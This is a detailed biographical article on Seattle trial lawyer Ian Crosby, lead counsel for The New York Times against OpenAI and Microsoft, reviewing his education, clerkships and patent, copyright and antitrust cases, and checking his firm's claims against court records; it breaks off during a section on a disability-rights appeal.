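# The career of Ian Crosby, lead counsel for The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

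## Education, clerkships and the Seattle office of Susman Godfrey

Ian Crosby is an American trial lawyer and a partner in the Seattle office of Susman Godfrey, a law firm that handles only litigation. People outside the legal profession know him mostly as lead counsel for The New York Times in the copyright suit it filed in December 2023 against Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When the Times sued, Crosby had been licensed to practice law for twenty-five years and had worked mainly on patent, copyright and antitrust disputes.

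Most of the biographical detail comes from Susman Godfrey, whose web page on Crosby is labeled "attorney advertising". That hardly matters for degrees and dates, but it is a reason for caution about who did what in a case, as the Novell settlement of 2004 illustrates.

### Reed College and the University of Texas

Crosby earned his B.A. from Reed College in Portland, Oregon, in 1995, with a faculty commendation. His main published work from those years is a statistical study of car seizures by the Portland police. In December 1989, the police began seizing the cars of people who kept driving after losing their licenses for drunk driving, and of certain habitual traffic offenders. Nobody knew whether the seizures worked. Reed's Public Policy Workshop tried to find out with a telephone survey in 1992, but the survey failed because only 12 of the 194 households it reached, all linked to offenders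 by police files, reported losing a vehicle.

In *Portland's Asset Forfeiture Program* (1996), Crosby used police bureau records of 5,493 arrests from 1990 to 1994. Officers had seized the vehicle in 610 of them. He measured how long each driver went before the next arrest using event-history analysis, which can also include drivers whom police had not rearrested by the end of the study. After controlling for age, sex, race, prior arrests and the level of policing, he found that drivers who had lost their vehicles were rearrested about half as often as the others.

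Officers did not pick the cars at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. One difference was that the comparison group included some drivers whose suspensions had nothing to do with alcohol, which Crosby argued would make seizure look less effective than it was. He conceded that he could not test whether the threat of seizure kept other people from driving. A Slovenian police college published the study in a 1996 volume on policing, when Crosby was in law school.

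That was the University of Texas School of Law, which gave him a J.D. with high honors in 1998. He was an articles editor of the Texas Law Review, the student-run journal, and won the school's awards for the highest achievement in several subjects. Two of them were patent litigation and antitrust, which became two of his main fields. A directory profile, Avvo's *Ian Bradford Crosby*, also lists a 1998 piece of his in the Review, "Worlds in Stone: Gadamer, Heidegger, and Constitutional Originalism". Gadamer and Heidegger were German philosophers who wrote about interpretation, and originalism is the view that the US Constitution still means what it meant when its makers adopted it. (Crosby reads German; he holds a 1989 certificate from the Goethe Institut in Bremen.)

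### Two clerkships

After law school Crosby clerked for Judge John Coughenour of the federal trial court in Seattle (1998–99) and then for Judge Robert Boochever of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1999–2000). Super Lawyers' *Ian Crosby*, another directory profile, dates his Washington State license to 1998.

A law clerk is a judge's legal assistant, usually a recent graduate with excellent marks who stays for a year or two. Clerks read the lawyers' filings, research the law, advise the judge on how to rule and often write first drafts of opinions. Parker Folse, who opened Susman Godfrey's Seattle office, clerked for a Ninth Circuit judge and then for Supreme Court Justice William Rehnquist, and described the job in Lawdragon's *Lawyer Limelight* (2016). Folse disagreed with much of Rehnquist's philosophy but treated both judges as his clients, because he had not been appointed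 to the bench himself. He came to think that many judges start from a sense of what is fair in a case, and that lawyers are mistaken to ignore this when they write briefs.

Crosby clerked in a federal district court and in the court of appeals that reviews its decisions. In a district court, a single judge rules on the parties' motions and presides over any trial. The loser can appeal to the regional court of appeals, where a panel, normally of three judges, reviews the record without hearing witnesses and decides whether the trial judge made an error serious enough to change the result. The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including Washington, so appeals from Coughenour's rulings ordinarily go to Boochever's court. Patent appeals instead go to the Federal Circuit, a specialized court in Washington, D.C., wherever the case began. Several of Crosby's later cases ended there.

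### A firm that votes on its cases

Stephen Susman and Gary McGowan founded the firm in Houston in 1980 with seven lawyers and one very large case, a class action accusing cardboard box makers of fixing prices. According to The American Lawyer's *Small Is Beautiful* (2005), all but one defendant settled, and Susman took the last to trial and won more than $200 million. Lee Godfrey, a law professor, joined in 1983.

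The firm's business is based on contingency fees, which depend on the result and are usually a share of what the client recovers. A lawyer on a pure contingency fee earns nothing if the client recovers nothing. In 1980, American lawyers used such fees mostly in personal injury cases, and Susman's idea was to use them in large disputes between businesses. According to the firm's memorial page, *Stephen D. Susman (1941-2020)*, he believed a case was not worth litigating if the lawyer would not take it on contingency. From the 1990s the firm also used other arrangements, including fixed fees, success bonuses and plain hourly billing.

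In 2004 the firm divided its caseload evenly between plaintiffs and defendants but earned 80 percent of its revenue from contingency fees, so choosing the wrong cases was expensive. It had an unusual way of choosing them. A lawyer who wanted to take a contingency case circulated a memo and then defended it at a weekly Wednesday afternoon meeting, where every lawyer present had one vote, including the newest associates (lawyers who are not yet partners). Associates sometimes outnumbered partners. The American Lawyer's reporter doubted that junior lawyers spoke up in front of the founders and asked one about it. She said she had kept quiet for nine months but now asked questions all the time.

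The firm sometimes lost cases it had voted to take. In 2003 it spent four months in an Alaska courtroom representing salmon fishermen who said fish buyers had conspired to hold down prices. It sought at least $200 million from the companies that had not settled, but the jury found no conspiracy.

Susman and Godfrey also expected each lawyer to represent both plaintiffs and defendants. Crosby has done so, acting for inventors enforcing their patents and for technology companies accused of infringement.

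### Seattle

Folse moved to the Seattle area in 1995 because he and his wife had enjoyed a vacation there. "We had no business here, no business plan to be here," he told Lawdragon. Susman and Godfrey suggested that he stay with the firm and open an office, so he sublet a room at the end of another firm's hallway and hired a secretary.

When he arrived in Microsoft's home region, he had never worked for the company, and this proved a major advantage. According to *Goliath Slayer* (Anderson, 2023), many of the city's largest firms had done work for Microsoft and could not easily sue it. Lawyers also had to take cases against Microsoft on contingency, which few in Seattle then did. The office grew by about one lawyer a year for two decades and had 25 by 2023. Folse retired at the end of 2024. The whole firm had 62 lawyers in late 2004 and 188 according to a more recent directory entry, Benchmark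 Litigation's *Susman Godfrey*.

Neither Susman Godfrey nor the directories, including Super Lawyers, Avvo and Best Lawyers' *Ian B. Crosby*, give the year Crosby joined the firm or the year he became a partner. He probably joined between 2000, when his second clerkship ended, and 2004, the date of the first case the firm credits to him. His credentials were typical of the firm's recruits. Twenty of its 28 associates in 2004 had clerked for federal judges, and Susman and Folse had both been editors-in-chief of the Texas Law Review. The firm then generally made associates partners after four years, or three if they had clerked, but this does not establish when Crosby was promoted.

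Susman Godfrey's profile of Crosby, whose latest entries date from 2024, lists him as a member of the firm's executive committee. He has also sat on the executive committees of the Washington State Bar Association's intellectual property section and the Seattle Intellectual Property American Inn of Court, a club in which judges and experienced lawyers train younger ones. According to the firm, he runs the Inn's mentorship program, while Lawdragon's *Ian B. Crosby* lists him as the Inn's membership chair, apparently an earlier post. He is also the firm's pro bono partner for the Giffords Law Center to Prevent Gun Violence.

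Chambers, a guide that grades lawyers in bands, puts Crosby in Band 3 for intellectual property in Washington State. Best Lawyers has listed him since 2018. Super Lawyers included him in "Rising Stars", its list of younger lawyers, from 2004 to 2009 and in its main list in 2025 and 2026. Since the Times suit, he has also appeared on Lawdragon's annual list of 100 leading advisors on AI and legal technology (2024 to 2026) and on Business Insider's 2024 AI Power List, where he was the only lawyer.

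### Novell's claims against Microsoft

The earliest matter on Crosby's list is the firm's work for Novell, which made NetWare, an operating system for the servers that link office computers. Pinsent Masons' *Microsoft settles Novell's antitrust claim* reports that Novell accused Microsoft of using its monopoly to disrupt NetWare's sales. Novell had already taken that complaint to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and had joined the Commission's case against Microsoft.

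The work came to Susman Godfrey through Folse, who had met the opposing Seattle trial lawyers in the Alaska fishermen's case. One of them brought him into Caldera's antitrust suit against Microsoft, which Microsoft settled in 2000 for a reported $275 million. Caldera's owner had founded Novell, which hired Folse next.

Folse told his colleagues at a Wednesday meeting that he wanted to negotiate before suing. The European case gave him leverage, and if talks failed the firm could use the evidence the Commission had already gathered. For about a year the two sides met privately for what he later called "a paper trial." Mediation began in September 2004. On the night of November 3 he emailed the firm that Microsoft had agreed in principle to pay $536 million, of which about $88 million would go to Susman Godfrey. The firm never filed a complaint in the case, and the fee was the largest contingency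 fee it had ever earned.

Novell (2004) put the $536 million settlement figure in the headline of its press release on November 8, and Microsoft (2004) announced the same sum that day, so Crosby's page is wrong to describe it as "a confidential amount" that The New York Times later reported. In exchange, Novell gave up its antitrust claims over NetWare and withdrew from the European case, and Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing. The firm's label for the matter, "Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.", is also a little misleading, since it reads like the name of a lawsuit and there was none over NetWare. The suit Novell announced against Microsoft that day concerned the word processor WordPerfect, which the settlement did not cover.

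The public record does not show what Crosby did for Novell. The American Lawyer, Lawdragon and Anderson all credit Folse, with some early help from Susman, and none of them mentions Crosby. The firm's list names Novell as a client but does not describe his part. It uses the words "lead counsel" for several of his cases, but only recent ones, so their absence here proves little. If the Seattle office added one lawyer a year, it would have had about ten in 2004. Crosby could easily have worked on the claim as a junior colleague of Folse's, but that is a guess, so the $536 million is better credited to the firm than to him.

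The two men did share at least one later case. Crosby's profile and Susman Godfrey's *Parker C. Folse* both list the defense of Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, a company owned by Alaska Natives, in a Maryland federal court. The plaintiff wanted a finder's fee of about $100 million for a government contract. The firm says Arctic Slope won complete summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because the key facts are not in dispute. The firm also does not say how the lawyers divided the work in this case.

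## Patent cases for inventors and for accused companies

Federal Circuit opinions begin by listing the lawyers on each side and who argued, so Crosby's patent appeals are easier to check than the Novell settlement. He is listed in at least five opinions between 2014 and 2024, for three clients: DDR Holdings, which owned e-commerce patents; Queen's University in Ontario; and the property website Zillow. Another lawyer argued each time, but this reveals little about who ran the cases, because an argument usually lasts about fifteen minutes a side and firms often give it to someone other than the lawyer in charge.

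### DDR Holdings and the Alice test

A patent ends with numbered claims, which define what its owner can stop other people from doing. The invention in each claim must be new and must not have been obvious to people in the field. Section 101 of the Patent Act separately requires that the invention be a kind of thing that can be patented, which is called patent eligibility. Abstract ideas are not eligible, however new they are, and neither are laws of nature.

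Software often runs into this problem, because a program may only carry out a familiar idea quickly. The Supreme Court addressed it in June 2014 in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. Alice's patents covered a computer that acted as go-between in financial trades, so that neither side had to trust the other to pay. The Court applied a two-step test, in which a judge first asks whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea. If it does, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" in the rest of the claim, something that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Using a go-between was an old business practice, and Alice had added only an ordinary computer, which was not enough, so the Court held its patents invalid.

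The ruling quickly changed results in the Federal Circuit. Berkowitz (2014), a patent lawyer, pointed out that in November 2014 the court rejected software claims it had twice found eligible. The claims covered offering people media online in exchange for viewing an advertisement. The court decided DDR's case three weeks later.

DDR's patents went back to 1998 and addressed a problem on the early web, where a site lost visitors when they clicked on a merchant's advertisement. DDR's system instead sent the click to another company's server. That server identified the site the visitor had come from, fetched a stored description of its appearance (logo, colors, fonts) and combined this with the merchant's product information in a new page. The visitor could buy the product while apparently still on the first site.

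DDR sued eleven companies in January 2006, including Expedia, Travelocity and Orbitz. The case then paused for about four years while the Patent Office re-examined DDR's patents at DDR's request and confirmed them. Most of the defendants eventually settled. In October 2012 a Texas jury heard the claims against National Leisure Group, a travel agency that sold cruises, and Digital River, an e-commerce company. The jury found that National Leisure had infringed both patents still at issue, one from 2006 and one from 2010, and that Digital River had infringed the older one. It awarded $750,000 against each company. DDR had asked for $6.04 million from National Leisure alone. Digital River settled while the appeal was pending, and National Leisure continued the appeal alone.

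National Leisure argued that DDR had patented an abstract idea, but it was inconsistent about what the idea was. Its descriptions included "making two web pages look the same" and "syndicated commerce on the computer using the Internet". In the Federal Circuit's *DDR Holdings, LLC v. Hotels.com, L.P.* (2014), Judge Chen held for a 2–1 majority that the 2010 patent was eligible under any of these descriptions. He reasoned that losing visitors when they clicked a link was a problem specific to the internet, and that DDR's server solved it by overriding what a hyperlink normally does.

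Judge Mayer, dissenting, thought DDR had simply moved an old arrangement online. National Leisure had once sold vacations from displays inside BJ's Wholesale Club stores, and one of DDR's inventors had described the innovation as taking "something that worked in the real world" and doing it on the internet. Chen answered that a shopper who walks up to a kiosk does not suddenly find herself in a different building. Mayer also objected that the patents set out a goal but no new technology for reaching it. He wrote that some of their advice "borders on the comical", such as that two pages will look alike if they share colors, layout and logos.

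Writing for the majority, Chen conceded that the invention was less complex than, for instance, a better method of compressing data, and warned that other patents on internet problems could still fail.

The appeals judges overturned much of the trial judgment. They held that the jury had no good basis for finding the 2006 patent new. Digital River had been selling a similar system since August 1996, two years before DDR's filing date, and had advertised that its pages kept the "look and feel" of the seller's site. Because the jury had awarded a single sum of $750,000 for both patents, the judges also threw out that award and the interest on it, and told the trial judge to work out what DDR should get for the 2010 patent alone.

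This argument did not affect the 2010 patent because neither defendant had raised it against that patent. The Federal Circuit declined to speculate about whether Digital River's earlier system would have invalidated the 2010 patent too, and noted that an eligible invention can still be unpatentable for other reasons. According to Susman Godfrey's page on Crosby, he was co-lead counsel in a 2018 case in which the Patent Office's appeal board upheld every challenged claim of a DDR e-commerce patent. The page's entry on the case does not identify the patent.

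The firm also claims that *DDR* was the first Federal Circuit decision after *Alice* to uphold a software patent on eligibility and, for eighteen months, the only one. It was the first. Mintz's *CAFC Finds Patent Claiming Software-Related Invention is Patentable* (2014), a law firm's note published five days after the decision, also calls it that. The eighteen months is slightly rounded up. The court issued the next such decision, *Enfish v. Microsoft*, about a type of database, on May 12, 2016, a little over seventeen months after *DDR*.

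Louis Hoffman, a patent lawyer from Arizona, argued the appeal for DDR, and the court listed Crosby as the only other lawyer on DDR's side. Crosby's firm says it also obtained the trial judgment. The court did not name the trial lawyers in its opinion, and the firm does not call Crosby lead counsel in this case.

Another of the firm's patent clients, Two-Way Media, won far more money. A Texas jury awarded it $27.5 million against AT&T over patents on live streaming, and interest raised the total to about $40 million, according to Troutman's *Federal Circuit Review*. Crosby's page lists this as a $40 million judgment that the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2015, but the court never considered whether the verdict was right. AT&T's lawyers had missed the deadline to appeal after relying on mislabeled notices from the trial court. The judges held 2–1 that the lawyers should have checked the online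 docket, according to the ABA Journal's *Oops! Mislabeled docket notices don't excuse blown deadline in $40M appeal*. The firm does not describe what Crosby did in the case. In 2017, in a separate suit against Comcast, the Federal Circuit held Two-Way Media's streaming patents ineligible.

### Queen's University and the patent-agent privilege

Inventors can apply for a US patent through a patent agent instead of a lawyer. Patent agents have no law license, but the Patent Office has registered them to prepare applications and argue for them before its examiners. In 1963 the Supreme Court held in *Sperry v. Florida* that this work is the practice of law and that a state cannot forbid agents from doing it. The decision did not settle whether clients could keep their communications with an agent out of court, as they can with a lawyer. Finnegan's *Nonattorney Patent-Agent Privilege Recognized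 by the Federal Circuit* notes that district courts disagreed on this question and the Federal Circuit had never ruled on it.

Queen's University owned three patents on devices that respond to a user's attention, for example by pausing a video when the viewer looks away. In January 2014 it sued Samsung in Texas, alleging that the SmartPause feature on Samsung's devices infringed the patents. When Samsung asked for documents, the university withheld its employees' communications with the patent agents who had handled the applications. A magistrate judge ordered the university to hand them over, finding that the attorney-client privilege did not cover non-lawyers and that no separate privilege for patent agents existed. The district judge agreed but put the order on hold so that the university could ask the Federal Circuit to review it.

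The university could have brought an ordinary appeal only after the case ended, and by then Samsung would have read the documents. It therefore asked for a writ of mandamus, an order by which a higher court makes a lower one correct a clear error at once. Courts grant these rarely, and only to someone with no other adequate remedy. Samsung replied that the judges could deal with the question in a normal appeal. The matter had also become somewhat less urgent, because the lawsuit was on hold while the Patent Office reviewed the university's patents. The Federal Circuit took up the question anyway in *In re Queen's University at Kingston* (2016), because the judges thought that other litigants would soon bring them the same dispute and that a later ruling could not restore the university's confidentiality.

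The judges recognized a patent-agent privilege by a 2–1 vote. Judge O'Malley's main reason was that Congress had let applicants choose between a lawyer and an agent. The law firm Banner Witcoff (2016) quotes her as writing that it "should be of no moment" whether a client communicates with a lawyer or an agent. An inventor who had to give up confidentiality to hire a cheaper or more technically expert agent would not have much of a choice.

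The privilege covers communications that are reasonably necessary for preparing a patent application, pursuing it, or handling another Patent Office proceeding in which the agent may take part. It doesn't cover advice on buying or selling a patent, or most advice on whether somebody else infringes one, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service. The patent owner must also show that the privilege applies to each communication, as the law firm McKool Smith points out. The case went back to the trial court, which had to decide under the new rule which communications on its list the university could withhold.

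Judge Reyna dissented. Courts start from a presumption against new privileges, since each one keeps relevant evidence out of a case, and he saw no real need for this one. If there was a need, he wrote, Congress should deal with it. He also warned that the privilege would be complicated to apply, and Foley & Lardner, another law firm, thought the majority might have underestimated this difficulty. The warning seems fair, because an agent who drafts a claim with a competitor's product in mind could easily mix protected and unprotected advice in the same email.

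Crosby's page describes the ruling as applying "the attorney-client privilege" to patent agents. That is too broad, since the court created a separate, narrower privilege. The firm's announcement at the time, Susman Godfrey (2016), used the more careful phrase "some degree of privilege".

Shawn Blackburn of the firm's Houston office argued the petition, and the court listed Crosby and Rachel Black of the Seattle office with him. The trade magazine *Managing IP* gave Crosby an Editor's Choice Award in 2017 for his work on it.

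The university did less well with the patents themselves. The Patent Office's appeal board invalidated claims the university had asserted against Samsung (Griffis, 2017, *School Tells Fed. Circ. PTAB Botched Samsung Sensor Case*). Blackburn argued the university's appeal to the Federal Circuit, and Crosby was again among its lawyers (*Queen's University at Kingston v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd.*, 2018). The Supreme Court then refused the university's request to review the case (*Queen's Univ. at Kingston v. Samsung Elecs. Co.*, 2018). The privilege ruling has therefore mattered more to other patent applicants than to the university.

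### IBM v. Zillow

IBM brought two patent suits against Zillow, which Crosby also represented in copyright cases. The firm lists him as Zillow's lead counsel both in the trial court in Seattle and on appeal. His task was the opposite of the one in *DDR*, because he had to show that an ordinary person with pen and paper could do what the patents described.

 In legal terms, Zillow needed the judges to find that IBM had claimed abstract ideas and added nothing inventive to them.

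One of the patents covered searching on a map. The user draws a shape on the map, and the system selects the items inside it, deselects those outside, and updates a list beside the map to match. A house hunter could outline a neighborhood, for example. Judge Thomas Zilly found that a person could do the same by hand with a printed map, a list, a transparent overlay, an erasable marker, some opaque paper and a pair of scissors. The person would have to wipe off the old shape to draw a new one, and the computer only made this process faster.

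In the Federal Circuit's *IBM v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), all three judges agreed with him about this patent. They added that its claims named results, such as "selecting" and "synchronizing", without explaining how a computer should achieve them. IBM argued that it had improved how people use computers to explore large amounts of data, and that a judge must accept a complaint's factual allegations at that early stage. The court answered that this rule applies only to specific and plausible allegations, and that IBM had offered only conclusions. IBM's own invention papers also weakened its case, because they acknowledged "[q]uite a bit of art" (earlier work) on selecting a shape on a map.

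The judges split over a second patent, on sorting the objects in a display into layers and emphasizing some of them. The majority thought mapmakers had long done this on paper maps and that a person could do what the patent described with colored pencils and translucent paper. Judge Stoll agreed about most of the claims but would have let IBM continue with two, which covered rearranging the layers and moving objects between them. She noted that a paper map does not let its reader keep changing it, and she thought the court had to accept, for the time being, the IBM expert's account of how these features made a crowded screen readable.

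The number of patents that Zillow defeated depends on which rulings one counts. IBM asserted seven in its first suit, filed in 2019. Zillow asked Zilly to find four of them ineligible on the pleadings (the parties' opening papers), without a trial. He found two ineligible, and the Federal Circuit considered those two in 2022. In the second suit, the trial court found every asserted claim ineligible. IBM appealed again, and the firm says the Federal Circuit affirmed the result for two patents in *IBM v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024), with Stoll again dissenting in part.

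In all, the appeal court held four patents ineligible. The firm's figure of eleven patents dismissed "on the papers" covers both suits in the trial court. The 2022 opinion does not record what happened to the other five patents in the first suit. A patent can drop out of a case without being ruled invalid, for example because its owner withdraws it, so the eleven dismissals do not necessarily mean that eleven patents were invalid.

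Katherine Peaslee argued the 2022 appeal and Steven Seigel the 2024 one, both from the Seattle office. The court listed Crosby among Zillow's other lawyers each time. The firm describes him as lead counsel, and the opinions are consistent with that but do not confirm it.

### Both sides of the eligibility question

In *DDR*, Crosby's client had to show that its patent addressed a problem that existed only on the internet, and National Leisure failed to rebut this by pointing to a vacation display at BJ's. A similar comparison succeeded for Zillow, his client in the IBM cases, where the example of an overlay and scissors showed that people had already solved the problem on paper.

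Susman Godfrey expects its lawyers to represent both patent owners and accused companies, so Crosby's switch is unremarkable. The two results are also compatible, because DDR's claims set out step by step how a server should respond to a click, while IBM's mostly listed what the user would see. But the difference is one of degree. Mayer objected that DDR had claimed a goal without any new technology, which is close to the reason IBM lost, and one more vote for his view in 2014 would have invalidated DDR's patent.

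*DDR* is also the only case on the firm's list in which Crosby's side won an eligibility ruling for a patent owner. The later eligibility rulings on the list all favored accused companies. In 2016 a complaint against the fitness tracker maker Jawbone ended after the patents were found ineligible, and in 2017 the security software company Bitdefender won summary judgment against Uniloc on the same ground. The firm does not call Crosby lead counsel in either case. He continued to represent patent owners, serving as co-lead counsel for AlmondNet in a patent suit against Oath. The suit settled after AlmondNet defeated eight petitions for the Patent Office to review its patents.

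## Copyright, antitrust and disability-rights cases

Crosby defended Zillow, also his client in the IBM cases, in *VHT v. Zillow*, a copyright case that ran from 2015 to 2023. VHT, a photography company, accused Zillow of misusing tens of thousands of pictures. Crosby argued both appeals himself, whereas another lawyer argued each of the patent appeals in which the Federal Circuit listed him as counsel.

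### VHT v. Zillow

VHT photographs houses for real estate agents and brokers. It keeps the copyright and generally licenses clients to use the pictures only for marketing the house shown. The clients sent the pictures to Zillow through automatic data feeds and promised in their contracts with Zillow that they had the right to do so. Zillow called photos "evergreen" if the contract let it keep them forever and "deciduous" if it had to take them down once the house sold.

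In February 2013 Zillow launched Digs, a section of its website for people planning to remodel. Its staff picked evergreen photos of attractive rooms and tagged them by features such as style, cost and color so that users could search them. The first 20,000 photos included 870 of VHT's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022), a VHT sales executive learned of Digs from a press release, was "intrigued", and spent months trying to license photos to Zillow. Zillow ended the talks in July 2013. A year later VHT first accused Zillow of infringement, in a letter, and in July 2015 it sued.

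VHT also claimed that 54,257 photos had stayed up on Zillow's ordinary listing pages after the houses sold. Judge James Robart of the federal trial court in Seattle rejected this claim in December 2016, before the trial, as GeekWire's *Zillow loses $8.3M federal copyright lawsuit* notes. A company directly infringes copyright only if it causes the copying itself, so the owner of a photocopier is not directly liable when a customer copies a book on it. Judge McKeown (2019), in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.*, agreed with Robart on appeal. The agents and brokers had chosen and uploaded the listing photos and told Zillow how long it could use each one, and Zillow had built its software to follow those instructions.

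The other claim, over 28,125 photos on Digs, went to a jury in January 2017. A copyright owner who wins can ask for its actual loss or for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages within a range fixed by law, normally $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if it was innocent, meaning the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing.

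The jury found against Zillow on all 28,125 Digs photos. It awarded VHT $1,500 for each of the 3,373 photos it found Zillow had infringed willfully and $200 for each of the 15,939 infringed innocently. The other 8,813 did not qualify for statutory damages, so VHT received its actual loss, which the jury put at $2.84 a photo. A later order in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc. et al* gives the resulting judgment as $8,272,328.92. The figures in GeekWire's report total about $55,000 more because they include $2.84 for every photo, but VHT could not collect both kinds of damages for the same photo.

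That June, Judge Robart (2017), in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc. et al*, threw out most of the verdict. The parties had agreed on a spreadsheet showing that 22,109 of the photos never appeared on Digs, and McKeown rejected VHT's later argument that some of them had. Another 2,094 had appeared only because users saved them to personal boards, so the users had made those copies. Zillow remained liable for 3,923 photos: 3,921 that its staff had selected and tagged, one user-saved photo that it had also emailed, and one in a blog post. The *Final Judgment* (2017) awarded VHT $4,053,867.64 for them.

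### The fair use defense

On appeal Zillow no longer disputed copying the 3,921 tagged photos, but argued that this was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. When judging purpose, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character and does not simply replace it. Robart had ruled before the trial that making the photos searchable was not fair use.

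Zillow argued that Digs was a search engine, and courts had ruled for search engines in earlier copyright cases. The Ninth Circuit had allowed the small copies in image search results because they direct people to the original pictures. Another appeals court had allowed Google Books, which copied millions of whole books but showed readers only snippets.

McKeown agreed that Digs was a kind of search engine but did not think that settled the fair-use question. Digs searched only Zillow's own collection. It displayed VHT's photos whole and at full size, and the results led to other Zillow pages or to shops, not to VHT. On Digs, as in a listing, the photos were used to show off a room. VHT had licensed only a handful of photos for such secondary uses, and none to a searchable database, but it was trying to build that market and had approached Zillow, among other companies.

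The Ninth Circuit therefore rejected the defense. Disney, the recording industry's trade association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had filed briefs in the case. The ruling was a clear loss for Crosby, who had raised the same defense that OpenAI and Microsoft have since used against his client, the Times.

### From $8.3 million to $1.9 million

The Ninth Circuit found too little evidence that Zillow had infringed willfully and vacated the willfulness finding for the 2,700 photos it still covered. Those photos accounted for all but $3,867.64 of the judgment. VHT's letter had identified the photos by street address, but Zillow needed a number from each photo's web address to find them reliably. VHT had also failed to produce its signed contracts when Zillow asked for them. The judges thought it reasonable for Zillow to keep trusting its suppliers.

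Robart decided the damages again in January 2022, without a jury. He accepted that Zillow had acted in good faith, but found that it had added 2,312 of the 2,700 photos after receiving VHT's letter, the last of them seven months after VHT sued. He also found that Zillow did not start removing the photos until July 2016, and he saw no evidence that it had asked for the web addresses before the lawsuit.

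Zillow argued that it had infringed all 2,700 photos innocently, because it reasonably believed it was doing nothing wrong. Robart rejected that test as circular. Under the statute, Zillow had to show that it had no reason to believe it was infringing, and it had a reason once VHT sent its letter of July 10, 2014. He therefore found innocent infringement only for the 388 photos on Digs before the letter, and awarded the $200 minimum for each. He awarded $800 for each of the others, slightly above the normal minimum, to deter companies from putting works into a new product without checking their licenses. VHT had asked for $3,000 a photo.

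The failed 2013 license talks had hurt Zillow's fair use defense by showing that VHT had a market to lose, but they helped Zillow here because VHT had negotiated for months without complaining of infringement.

The total at each stage is the sum of the per-photo amounts. The 2022 decision awarded $1,927,200 for the 2,700 photos and kept the undisputed amounts for the rest.

| Stage | Calculation | Total |
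|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict, February 2017 | 3,373 × $1,500 + 15,939 × $200 + 8,813 × $2.84 | $8,272,328.92 |
| Final judgment, July 2017 | 2,700 × $1,500 + 2 × $200 + 1,221 × $2.84 | $4,053,867.64 |
| Decision of January 2022 | 2,312 × $800 + 388 × $200 + 2 × $200 + 1,221 × $2.84 | $1,931,067.64 |

This was still a large amount compared with Digs's revenue. Zillow had once forecast more than $48 million a year, but by 2017 Digs brought in less than $360,000 a year.

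Both sides appealed again, and Crosby argued for Zillow in February 2023. Zillow argued that VHT's photos were a single compilation because VHT had registered them with the Copyright Office as a database. The law allows only one award for a compilation, so this argument would have eliminated nearly all of VHT's award, leaving at most $30,000 for the 2,700 photos. Judge McKeown (2023) rejected it in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.*, writing that Zillow had copied individual photos, which VHT also licensed individually, and had taken nothing from the database's arrangement.

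Zillow also argued that VHT had sued too early, before the Copyright Office had registered the photos. In 2019, after VHT sued, the Supreme Court held that owners must wait for registration, but Zillow raised the point only after the first appeal. VHT had followed the Ninth Circuit's rule when it sued, and the deadline for a new suit had passed, so the judges excused the mistake. They also refused VHT's request for $1,500 a photo and left Robart's figures unchanged.

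Susman Godfrey does not list this second appeal on Crosby's page. It describes the first as a judgment for Zillow "on over 95% of claims", with the damages for the remainder vacated. The percentage is correct if each photo counts as a claim. VHT sued over 82,382 photos and Zillow was liable for 3,923, so Zillow won on 95.2 percent. But about two-thirds of the photos were listing photos, which Robart had dealt with before the trial. On Digs alone, Zillow won 86 percent. After the Ninth Circuit vacated the damages, Robart awarded a little under half of them again. Zillow ended up owing about 23 percent of the jury's figure, plus interest, which is a good result for a defendant but less one-sided than the firm's summary suggests.

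The firm calls Crosby lead counsel in Zillow's other cases but not in *VHT*. The two opinions name him as the lawyer who argued, which is better evidence of his role than that label would be.

### Stross, CoStar and the NFL

Zillow's win on the listing photos soon helped it defeat a suit by Alexander Stross, a photographer in Austin, Texas, who complained that Zillow had kept his pictures up after the houses sold. Crosby's firm says the case involved 106 photographs and names him as lead counsel. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal without hearing argument in *Stross v. Zillow, Inc.* (2023). Stross suggested that Zillow had obtained the photos itself as a Texas broker, but it did not register as one until July 2021, three months after he had asked it to take them down. He also argued that Zillow had failed to enforce the limits on its suppliers' licenses, but *VHT* had already ruled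 out that theory.

The firm dates this decision to 2024, but the court issued it on December 8, 2023. The order on legal fees came in February 2024. The firm says the court awarded Zillow its fees for the appeal. Law360's *9th Circuit Says Zillow Entitled to Fees but Questions Amount Requested* (2024) adds that the court questioned the amount.

Crosby is also co-lead counsel for CREXi, a commercial property website that its larger rival CoStar sued in 2020 for copying photographs. CREXi filed antitrust counterclaims accusing CoStar of shutting competitors out of the market. The trial judge dismissed them, but the Ninth Circuit revived them in 2025. CoStar had lost an earlier photo case against the listing site LoopNet, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that decision when it ruled for Zillow over its listing pages.

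In 2024 Crosby took part in the Los Angeles trial of a much larger antitrust case, over Sunday Ticket, a television package of National Football League games. Subscribers said the league and its teams had conspired to keep the price high. Crosby presented a damages expert, and in June the jury awarded the subscribers $4.7 billion, which antitrust law would have tripled.

On August 1, five weeks after the verdict, Judge Philip Gutierrez overturned it and entered judgment for the league. He ruled that the subscribers' two damages experts had used unreliable methods and that he should have excluded their testimony. Without that testimony, he held, no reasonable jury could have found that the subscribers as a group had suffered a loss. The subscribers appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

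### N.D. v. Reykdal

In March 2024 Crosby argued a Ninth Circuit appeal for two autistic students in Washington State, N.D. and E.A., who had lost their special education because of their age. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires states that take certain federal grants to provide free special education until a student's 22nd birthday, with an exception for students aged 18 to 21 if the state does not offer public education to other people of that age. Washington stopped providing special education at the end of the school year in which a student turned 21. Its public schools did not admit anyone else of that age either.

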